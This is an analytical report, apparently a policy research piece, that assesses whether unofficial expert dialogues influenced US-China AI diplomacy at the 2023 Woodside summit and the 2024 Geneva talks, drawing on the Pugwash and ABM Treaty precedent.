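One Cold War case shows how much researchers can learn about influence from archives and interviews. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences that grew out of this meeting gave American and Soviet scientists a place to talk about security when they had almost nowhere else to do so. In the 1960s, the American scientists used the conferences to argue against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles.

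They argued that if one country built a good defence, its rival could respond by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which would worsen the arms race. They also argued that defences would make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, because the attacker's defences would then have to stop only the missiles that survived the strike. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each of them just two defended sites, later reduced to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

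The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the main case that Pugwash contributed to the treaty. His book *Unarmed Forces* examined how Western and Soviet peace networks affected Moscow's policy. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), he recalled gaining access to the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) called *Unarmed Forces* the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics. Many of the other accounts came from people in or close to the movement.

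The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is good. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings. Two American scientists who had met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Rani, who went through Evangelista's evidence step by step, considered it strong on this point. von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, named two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who heard the argument in 1964 and then helped to persuade their government. Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms control advisers* describes a later letter in which a group of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had helped to convince their senior colleagues, though the letter dated this to the late 1960s.

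The evidence that the scientists influenced the Kremlin is weaker. The Soviet participants had personal and institutional connections to the small group of leaders who decided arms control policy, including Leonid Brezhnev. The government also paid attention. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABM systems while a Soviet military official opposed it, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller US–Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash. But Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly. Notes from a 1994 conversation, published on Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the Soviet archives held less than one might have hoped.

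One document in the official archives credits Pugwash with the ABM Treaty, but it is a participant's claim and therefore weak evidence. In September 1972 Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the Academy of Sciences on the movement's first 15 years. According to Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, he listed six agreements that he said had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty. But he wrote after the treaty was complete and, as Evangelista noted, was trying to justify continued government support. Such a report would not be very surprising even if Pugwash had influenced none of the six agreements. A note written by one of Brezhnev's advisers in 1969, before the treaty, would have been much stronger evidence.

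Testimony from negotiators is better evidence. Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) summarised a survey of the historical literature. The survey cited people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited Pugwash. How much their testimony adds depends on whether they had attended the conferences.

Scholars still disagree about how much the scientists mattered to the decision. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and they could hear the case against missile defence from American officials. They may also have concluded that the technology would not work, in which case they would lose little by giving it up. Evangelista thought none of these reasons was decisive and that some people in Moscow were still optimistic about missile defence. Rani considered the two accounts about equally likely. The Soviet government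 did use the scientists' reasoning in its public and private statements, but perhaps only because the Americans would understand it. Evangelista also lists wider influences, including the rough equality of the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race.

Others have been more cautious about Pugwash in general. Kraft and colleagues considered its impact open to debate, partly because many relevant sources are still classified. Kubbig (1998) used sources that scholars had not systematically examined before, and found evidence of both the conferences' importance as a forum and their limits.

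Scholars also disagree about how independent the delegates were, which matters for any dialogue with Chinese experts. China took part in Pugwash until the 1960s. The historian Gordon Barrett found that the Communist Party chose the Chinese delegates for political reliability, told them what to say and debriefed them when they came home. John Krige, reviewing this work for the forum in which Evangelista and colleagues wrote, objected that Western delegates weren't so independent either. Jerome Wiesner, a US presidential science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be relied on to present the views then circulating in Washington. A closely managed delegation is a poor source of new ideas for its own government, though its debriefings can still pass on the other side's ideas.

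The later evidence therefore makes it fairly certain that unofficial talks changed the views of some influential Soviet scientists, but much less certain that this changed Soviet policy. Even these conclusions depended on the opening of archives in Moscow. The comparison with China also has limits. Evangelista pointed out that unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, whereas Americans and Chinese have many other ways to meet. A Chinese official could have picked up an American idea almost anywhere. Evangelista also asked whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that their Soviet counterparts enjoyed, but did not answer the question.

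### Traces to look for

If unofficial dialogue influenced the outcomes of 2023 and 2024, it should have left at least some of the following traces.

- The experts had the idea before the government acted on it, and officials working on the outcome had a way to hear about it. A claim of influence cannot survive without both.
- For the Woodside summit, a government paper or an official's account links the proposal to discuss AI with something that officials learned from a dialogue before 15 November 2023.
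- For the Geneva talks, preparatory papers draw on the experts' reports, definitions or scenarios, or the officials who prepared for the meeting describe consulting participants.
- For the Lima statement, a draft or briefing from before 16 November 2024 cites the experts' understanding, or repeats some unusual wording that officials could not have taken from existing US policy.
- If the dialogue changed Beijing's position, Chinese officials resisted the nuclear principle at first and later accepted it for reasons that the Chinese participants had given them.
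- An official who took no part in the dialogue, and gains nothing by praising it, says that it made a difference and can explain how.

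## Did unofficial talks put AI on the November 2023 summit agenda?

The boldest claim for Track II's influence comes from a former senior US official who took part in the series of talks held in Thailand. The official told DefenseScoop in May 2024 that, without unofficial dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" that the leaders delivered at the Woodside summit. The official said AI was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their presidents.

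The participant claims, with some hedging, that the dialogues were necessary, and credits Track II in general, not just their own group. The mechanism is plausible, because an official who can't answer basic questions about a subject has good reason to keep it off a president's agenda. But the participant did not name anyone in either government who had been uncomfortable with AI and then changed their mind. The participant had retired from government before joining the series in about 2018, and so could know about the preparations for Woodside only from other people.

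The participant also had an interest in believing the claim. The group wanted to start work on AI and chemical and biological weapons, and it had critics who doubted the value of such meetings. A sincere participant could easily have said the same thing if Track II had made no difference, so the statement is only weak evidence of its influence.

It is unclear from public accounts of the summit which seven results the participant had in mind. Biden announced three, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023): renewed military communications, cooperation against fentanyl, and talks on AI. The Associated Press (2023) listed these and a fourth, direct flights. *Xi, Biden tackle pressing issues* (Xu, 2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, named six subjects, including climate and exchanges between the two countries. A longer list could easily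 reach seven. If anything, the participant understated AI's prominence, since it was one of Biden's three headline results.

### How AI reached the agenda

Biden and Xi had agreed in Bali in November 2022 to restore high-level communication. Three months later, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the US Air Force shot it down, and Beijing suspended contacts. Chivvis (2026) reconstructed how contacts resumed, partly from interviews with 33 former Biden officials. The White House began with a back channel through Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador whom Beijing had sent to Washington and New York on a fact-finding trip. On 10 and 11 May 2023, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Vienna. Their private meetings became the main channel for preparing the summit.

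The three hardest subjects for that channel were Taiwan, technology competition and the war in Ukraine. Chivvis does not mention AI safety in describing the Vienna meeting, but the month after the meeting, Sullivan publicly proposed that nuclear powers keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

The earliest dated official offer to work with China on AI came when Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta on 16 and 17 September. A US official said afterwards that Washington had told China it was ready to work together on counternarcotics, AI and climate change (BusinessLIVE, 2023). The White House also named AI as a subject of the talks, according to the Daily Journal's *Biden’s national security adviser holds two days of talks in Malta*. The Chinese foreign ministry announced plans for consultations on Asia-Pacific affairs, maritime affairs and foreign policy, but its statement, as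 BusinessLIVE reported it, did not mention AI.

The United States therefore most likely proposed AI as a topic, by mid-September. China may also have made its own proposal, since Breaking Defense noted reports just before the summit that it was seeking a wider dialogue on AI. It is also unclear from the Malta offer who in Washington first suggested AI, or why. An expert's report could have played a part at that stage without leaving any public trace.

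Wang went to Washington on 27 October, met Biden, and worked with Sullivan to complete the preparations. On 9 November, two US officials previewed the summit for reporters. They did not include AI in their list of subjects, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). A Reuters reporter then asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, and one official replied that all three were "possible". The officials were probably being discreet, rather than indicating that AI was still a marginal subject a week before the summit, because the same answer covered fentanyl, which Chivvis puts at the top of the American agenda.

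On 11 November, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They agreed to much less. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), published the day before the summit, was closer to the outcome. Its sources expected a formal channel with some official participation, possibly a working group.

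Semafor also obtained the only known official remark before the summit that mentions unofficial talks in connection with it. Asked about the expected agreement, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, declined to give details but said that think tanks and experts from both countries had been discussing AI. The embassy clearly knew about the dialogues and considered them respectable enough to mention. But Liu did not say that they had led to the government talks, and a spokesperson who can't discuss a coming announcement might well mention something already public instead.

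This official path doesn't fit the participant's account very well. The participant described officials learning about AI and then raising it with their leaders, but Sullivan and Wang already worked at the top, with very few people in the room, and used the presidents' authority to get results from the bureaucracies below. Former officials told Chivvis that taking a request to the presidential level could get things done in Beijing outside the usual foreign ministry channels. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan recalled that Xi and Wang both seemed convinced that AI required some cooperation and authorised the talks, though with less urgency than the Americans felt. Staff must have briefed all four men, and unofficial dialogue may have helped the staff, but the leaders did not have to wait for a cautious bureaucracy to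 recommend talks.

Chivvis describes the preparations in detail without mentioning unofficial talks on AI. This is only slight evidence against the participant's claim, because the account gives the agreement on AI just a sentence or two, and former officials tend to remember their own diplomacy better than other people's. Still, the acknowledgements thank Kahl and Hass, who both work on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so Chivvis had contact with people who could have made the case for it.

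### What else could explain the agreement?

The order of events rules out some explanations for the American offer in Malta, though not for China's later acceptance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 19 July 2023 | Wang Yi and Henry Kissinger discuss AI in Beijing |
| 16–17 September 2023 | In Malta, the United States offers to work with China on AI |
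| 13 October 2023 | Kissinger and Graham Allison publish their article on AI arms control |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 27 October 2023 | Wang and Sullivan complete preparations in Washington |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | China and the United States attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England |
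| 15 November 2023 | Woodside summit |

ChatGPT's release made AI a subject for heads of government almost everywhere. Biden said after the summit that wherever he travelled, "every major leader" wanted to talk about AI's impact. The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, according to a Chinese expert in CSIS's *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a translated article about what the two governments might discuss.

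ChatGPT's release explains the timing better than Track II does. When Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was already three years old, and the series that later met in Thailand had been discussing AI for about four. Yet AI was still a new item on the US–China agenda a year later, as Breaking Defense observed. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Bali. The comparison is imperfect because the two summits differed in many ways, and experts may have needed an event like ChatGPT before officials would listen to them. But years of unofficial dialogue had not been enough to put AI on the agenda before ChatGPT's release.

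Biden's executive order on AI came six weeks after the Malta offer, so it could not have prompted that offer. But it is evidence that the White House had its own reasons to care about AI. In February, the administration had launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 45 other countries, but not China, had joined by November. In July, it had persuaded seven leading AI companies to make a joint pledge on safety. Officials who had done all this probably didn't need outsiders to make them comfortable raising AI with the president.

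Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative also came after Malta, but nine days before Wang's visit to Washington. It called for international cooperation on AI risks and an equal right for every country to develop the technology, but did not propose talks with the United States in particular. It matters here mainly because Chinese officials could now present talks with Washington as an application of Xi's own policy, which made supporting them less politically risky. Beijing had probably been preparing the initiative for some time, so its interest in AI diplomacy likely predates the announcement.

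At Bletchley, both governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. By then Wang and Sullivan had already finished preparing for the November summit, so Bletchley came too late to put AI on its agenda. But China's participation showed that it was willing to discuss AI safety with Western governments. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Semafor shortly afterwards that he thought the Chinese were looking for ways to work with the United States and others on AI.

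Talks on AI were a safe result for both governments, which wanted something to show after a bad year and were not going to get it from the hardest disputes. Good Morning America (2023) reported that the leaders issued no joint statement and made no progress on Taiwan. The American officials who previewed the summit had warned reporters not to expect "a long list of outcomes or deliverables". They aimed to manage competition and keep channels of communication open, and talks on AI suited both aims. The two governments had also recently set up working groups on economic and financial questions, so officials had a format to copy.

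Talks on AI also required few concessions. To get China's help against fentanyl, the United States had to lift sanctions it had imposed on a police forensic institute over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. Chivvis records no similar concession for the AI talks. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense before the summit that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Beijing may have had another reason to want the talks. According to Semafor, the journalist Bill Bishop wrote that it hoped to use an AI working group to complain about American technology controls.

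The attention that followed ChatGPT explains why governments that wanted a safe result chose AI over other harmless subjects. Together, that attention and the wish for a safe result are enough to explain why AI was on the agenda, even if Track II contributed nothing.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Semafor he had heard that US officials had approached China about military AI talks several times before and had "gotten burned", because they thought the Chinese were not engaging seriously. If that is right, American officials were ready for such talks before 2023, and the question is why China became willing.

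Unofficial dialogue could partly explain why China agreed to discuss AI, since Chinese experts had spent years discussing it with Americans and could have reassured their own government. But at Woodside China also agreed to reopen military communications, which it had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's military already understood the purpose of those communications. Its objections were political, and they eased as the relationship improved. The same improvement could explain China's new willingness to talk about AI.

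### Kissinger and Allison

Henry Kissinger does not fit neatly into any of the tracks. He had negotiated the opening to China as a US official in the early 1970s, and at 100 he was a private citizen with extraordinary access to its leaders. In Beijing in July 2023, he met Xi, Wang and Li Shangfu, the defence minister. Li was under US sanctions and was refusing to meet his American counterpart because of them.

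Kissinger was warning about AI before most politicians took an interest. In a talk at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he called AI the new frontier of arms control (Ignatius, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*). By May 2023 he was saying that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, as he had once done for nuclear weapons (Bove 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*).

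Kissinger discussed AI with Wang in Beijing on 19 July. Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US’ China policy needs Kissinger’s diplomatic wisdom* (2023) and Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023) both mention the discussion, but neither includes who raised the subject or what they said about it. Kissinger met Xi the next day, with Wang present. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official summary, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers Taiwan and the general state of relations but not AI. They may have discussed it anyway, since such summaries are selective.

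Kissinger's conversation with Wang is the best-documented case of a private American discussing AI with a Chinese decision-maker before the summit. It took place two months before Sullivan presented the American offer to Wang, so it could have made Wang more receptive, especially if Kissinger compared AI to nuclear arms control, as he was doing in public. But Wang had many other reasons to be thinking about AI that July, when the Security Council discussed it. And if Washington made the first proposal, Kissinger's visit would at most help explain why China accepted.

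Washington offered to work with China on AI four weeks before Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control*, so the article could not have inspired the offer. Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately at their November meeting in San Francisco. Each president would explain how he assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it stopped its companies from exporting dangers. The presidents would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, modelled on Track II, to inform their next discussion.

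The article could still have influenced how the presidents handled AI, but they announced talks between governments without the advisory group that was its most distinctive proposal. Kissinger and Allison also wrote that they had spoken with "key scientists in both governments", which suggests they could reach officials privately. They did not name the scientists or say whether any of them were helping to prepare the summit.

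Kissinger died two weeks after Woodside, and most of the claims made for him since concern his efforts, not their success. A review of his last book in The Spectator credited him with devoting his final years to bringing the two countries together to negotiate on AI. Two years after his death, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and a co-author of the book, wrote an essay, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, that did not credit him with the government talks. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) recommended the joint article as a starting point for learning about nuclear history. Allison had his own meetings with Xi and Wang, but Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu, writing in *The Harvard Crimson*, placed them in March 2024, four months after the summit.

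If Kissinger did influence Wang, that would show that a famous former statesman could reach China's leaders directly. But it would not support what the participant told DefenseScoop, because it would be little evidence that years of expert meetings had made officials comfortable with AI.

### Did the dialogues make officials readier?

The claim that AI would probably not have been on the agenda without Track II dialogue is poorly supported. Experts had the idea first (Fu Ying publicly urged official discussions in 2020) and had ways to reach officials. But no official is known to have linked the proposal for talks to anything learned in a dialogue. The American government also had its own interest in AI and had previously tried to discuss it with China. Leaders everywhere were discussing AI, and both sides needed an easy agreement.

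Officials have also explained the decision without crediting Track II. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that a senior US official, briefing reporters before the talks, pointed to America's long history of discussing safety with rivals, including the Soviet Union. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called Track II discussions valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments, and did not credit them with bringing those talks about. Sullivan has an obvious interest in presenting official diplomacy as important, but also knew more about the preparations than the participant could have.

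It is easier to believe that Track II made some officials more willing to discuss AI, but that the subject would have reached the presidents anyway. The organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had kept both governments informed, so at least a few officials had probably learned something from it. The effect is more likely to have mattered in Beijing than in Washington, because the Chinese government had been more reluctant and some of the Chinese experts worked close to it. Liu's remark to Semafor is loosely consistent with this.

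The available evidence can't show whether that readiness affected the agenda. It might have made a Chinese official quicker to say yes in September or October, or it might have changed nothing. The presidents needed very little knowledge of AI to agree that their governments should talk about it, though the officials they sent to Geneva six months later would need much more.

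## Did unofficial talks shape the May 2024 meeting in Geneva?

The Geneva talks are a good test of whether unofficial dialogue prepared the two governments to discuss AI. The organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had named such preparation as one of their aims a few weeks earlier, and their experts had been meeting for more than four years. If the preparation had worked, the governments should have arrived with similar agendas and with delegations that could talk to each other. People who attended the meeting or worked on the policy behind it have since described nearly the opposite. What the governments are known to have discussed also overlaps little with what the experts advised.

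### From Woodside to Geneva

The governments took six months to arrange the meeting. Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold a first round of talks, as Sun and Liu reported the following month. In April, Wang and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the plan in Beijing, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, which does not mention an agreed agenda.

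Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Biden's officials had "pushed hard" to bring AI safety to the two presidents and that Beijing was unreceptive at first. Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls, which limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Gewirtz thought they eventually agreed to talks because the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and they saw little to lose. With those motives, China may not have prepared very hard for the technical part. American officials also knew well before Geneva that their counterparts were likely to raise the export controls.

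On Friday 10 May, US officials described their plans to reporters. One said the talks would focus on risk and safety "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The Americans also expected to discuss AI's role in military and national security affairs. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that the two sides would compare their definitions of "risk" and "safety" and explain what they were doing about AI risks at home. According to *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024), the Americans would also describe their safety tests for AI products and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading companies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced only that the talks would cover subjects such as the technological risks and global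 governance of AI.

US officials expected no joint statement. They ruled out joint research and said that American "technology protection policies", which include export controls, were not up for negotiation.

### Who attended, and what the governments reported

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) named the American leaders the day before the meeting. The table draws on the readouts that each government published afterwards. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one.

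| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, Foreign Ministry |
| Institutions | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs office |
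| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| International aim | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Global governance of AI, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Neither list includes a defence ministry. The officials were mid-level, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

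The Chinese readout comes closest to a joint conclusion. According to the Foreign Ministry, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed their commitment to what the presidents had agreed. The White House affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. Neither government named a specific risk the two had agreed to work on.

The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Keaten and Chan pointed to China's digital surveillance system, which relies partly on AI, and Geopolitechs guessed that the Americans meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The complaint may also have covered military uses. Before the meeting, a US official described to Radio Free Asia how quickly China was adopting AI in civilian and military fields, then said the delegation would "reiterate our concerns about Beijing's use of AI".

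China's complaint is easier to interpret. The United States had tightened its chip controls repeatedly over the previous 18 months, and in August 2023 Biden had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Just before the talks, Reuters reported that Washington was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced AI models, which gave Chinese officials a new grievance.

Four people who were in the room told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which soon collapsed. They said the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to its complaint about export controls. The newspaper did not identify the four, but the emphasis on American hopes suggests that at least some of them were American. Their account doesn't necessarily contradict the low expectations officials had expressed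 publicly, since the delegation could have hoped for a serious discussion without expecting an agreement.

The Chinese representatives also proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans had rejected that idea in front of reporters four days before the meeting. Either the proposal was meant to make a point, or nobody had used the previous six months to find out which requests the other side might accept.

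### Did the governments take the experts' advice?

Before the Geneva meeting, people close to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published two pieces of advice for officials. In January 2024, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass proposed an agenda in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Hass worked on the dialogue, but he and Webster did not present the essay as its product. In April, Hass and Colin Kahl published a commentary that drew directly on the dialogue. The table compares the main recommendations from both pieces with public accounts of the official talks. The first five rows come from the April commentary and the last three from the January essay, though both discussed military AI.

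| The experts' advice | What officials said beforehand | What the readouts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss military uses of AI and unintended escalation | US officials expected to discuss military AI | Nothing |
| Discuss human oversight of AI-enabled military systems | No specific mention | Nothing |
| Discuss AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure | No specific mention | Nothing |
| Discuss AI that helps people make dangerous pathogens | No specific mention | Nothing |
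| Discuss deepfakes and disinformation | No specific mention | Nothing, unless "misuse" included them |
| Agree that only humans can decide on a nuclear launch | US officials declined to comment | Nothing |
| Keep export controls out of the talks | The US refused to negotiate on them | China protested against them |
| Don't use the talks to condemn Chinese surveillance | The US planned to raise concerns about Beijing's use of AI | The US complained of misuse |

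The readouts are short, so the delegations probably discussed some subjects that they omit. If the Americans used cyberattacks and pathogens to explain the risks of advanced systems, they would not have needed the experts to suggest such natural examples. In February 2024, Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* had already listed cyberattacks, misinformation and terrorists' development of chemical and biological weapons among the White House's main fears about AI.

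The experts had most to offer on military AI. It had been the core of their dialogue from the start, and Hass and Kahl's commentary put it first among the subjects for the governments to discuss. US officials mentioned it too, but they emphasised advanced systems, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The two sides of the dialogue may also have expected different things from the governments, since Xiao and Zhu had predicted that officials would probably avoid the subject.

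The officials' plan to compare definitions is the closest thing to a method borrowed from the unofficial talks. In Munich in February 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared definitions that their governments' agencies had published. Han describes a similar plan for the officials, but they were to discuss "risk" and "safety", whereas the experts had compared terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Asking what the other side means by its main terms is also an obvious way to begin a first meeting, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing at best.

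Webster and Hass were more successful as forecasters. They warned that if the governments lacked common objectives, the talks could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". They thought that China would fail if it tried to use the talks to settle the dispute over export controls, and that American criticism of surveillance would lead the dialogue into a "cul-de-sac". The complaints in the two readouts are close to those they warned about, but this isn't evidence that they influenced the meeting. If officials on both sides had followed their advice, they would have left the complaints out. The Americans did refuse to negotiate over export controls, but that was already US policy, and the essay took it for granted.

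The essay also suggested that the governments seek an early success by agreeing that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had recommended the same gesture in comments to Axios, calling it "not a huge sacrifice" but meaningful as a symbol. The officials announced no such understanding in Geneva.

### Did they discuss military AI or nuclear weapons?

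Published accounts conflict on what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that it "focused on AI military applications". If that were right, the governments would have taken up the experts' main recommendation. But MacCarthy and Schonander were writing from outside government two years later, and they gave no source. The officials who briefed the press described a meeting about the risks of advanced systems. The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times remembered an argument over runaway AI and export controls. They are better placed to know, and it would be odd for them to leave out the main subject.

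The Americans probably raised military AI in some form. Officials had told Nextgov and Radio Free Asia that they would, and the absence of a defence ministry did not prevent it, because Chhabra's White House job covered national security. But the officials mainly described to Radio Free Asia a complaint about the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, whereas Hass and Kahl had wanted the governments to discuss how both militaries could avoid starting a war by accident.

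There is less evidence on nuclear weapons. The State Department had been pressing China to match the American commitment to human control, so reporters asked before the meeting whether it would come up. An official replied that the delegations expected to discuss "the full range of risks" and would not prejudge the details. Six months later, Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) described the Geneva talks as "not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making", without identifying who believed this. The RSIS commentary, published a week after the meeting, proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

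Two later sources linked the 2024 AI diplomacy more closely with nuclear weapons. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, implied in ChinaTalk in September 2026 that the governments had launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Kimmel did not connect the group with Geneva, and neither readout mentions one. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the May 2024 dialogue with producing the later agreement on nuclear weapons. It does not explain how, and may mean only that the agreement followed the dialogue.

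Sullivan, who knew more than any of these writers, recalled that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the two governments must already have been discussing the nuclear principle, at least through some other channel, when their officials met in Geneva. He described the Geneva meeting separately, as a session on AI risks, and did not say that the nuclear principle came up there. Most likely, the delegations either did not discuss it or mentioned it only briefly.

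### Later judgements

Hass gave the harshest verdict, calling the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in a podcast that the Brookings Institution published in July 2026. He said each side had arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and what the talks would achieve. Hass was not in government in 2024 and must have learned this from others. His criticism is more credible because he had published advice to help officials plan the talks, and so had some reason to hope they would go well. However, blaming the diplomats is also convenient for him as a Track II organiser.

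Sullivan judged the meeting less harshly. He wrote that it "didn't produce any significant results" but was important because it took place at all, and that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He did not list those areas. Because he had been responsible for the talks, he had good reason to mention any larger achievement.

Other Americans blame the choice of delegates. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who led its policy on AI and China, recalled that Washington sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. McGuire wanted the United States to tighten its export controls, and an uncooperative Chinese delegation suits that argument. MacCarthy and Schonander, who wanted a cooperative technical exchange,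 also described a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. However, they cite McGuire on other points, so their account may not be independent.

The published lists only partly support this contrast. Beijing sent officials from its science and industry ministries and from its internet regulator, all of which deal with AI, and both American leaders held policy posts. The lists don't show who came from each ministry or who did most of the talking, so McGuire's impression of the meeting may still be right.

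Within days of the meeting, Geopolitechs pointed out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania had led the delegation to Geneva, although the ministry's arms control department usually handles negotiations on global AI governance. The writer inferred that Beijing regarded the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, like talks on climate change, with AI safety a secondary concern. The Americans wanted a professional exchange about safety. If this inference is right, the mismatch came from Beijing's decision about the meeting's purpose, and better briefing papers on AI would not have removed it.

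The same writer was far less disappointed than the Americans. The writer saw the meeting as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", as expected, and considered it already a success that the two governments could discuss the subject calmly. The writer also thought a second round was likely, but none took place while Biden was in office.

Chinese scholars who spoke to the state press saw export controls as relevant to the talks. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused the United States of tending to weaponise AI to keep its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences saw no sign that American hardliners would change their attitude. In their view, the United States was asking for cooperation on a technology that it was trying to stop China from developing.

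Two researchers at CISS, the Chinese host of the Track II dialogue, were more diplomatic. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) called the meeting a key measure for maintaining communication and controlling risks. They attributed the difficulties partly to different priorities, saying that the United States attaches great importance to AI in military affairs and cybersecurity, while China puts economic development first and worries about social stability. They did not expect the export controls to loosen soon, and they recommended regular meetings and small pilot projects in areas of common concern. They did not mention the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

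### What could the experts have prepared?

Nothing in the public record shows that the experts' work reached the Geneva delegations. No known preparatory paper draws on their definitions or scenarios, and the officials who have described the meeting do not mention consulting them. This alone is weak evidence, because preparatory papers remain closed. The mismatched agendas are stronger evidence against any influence, because two governments that had learned from their experts what to expect of each other would probably not have brought such different agendas.

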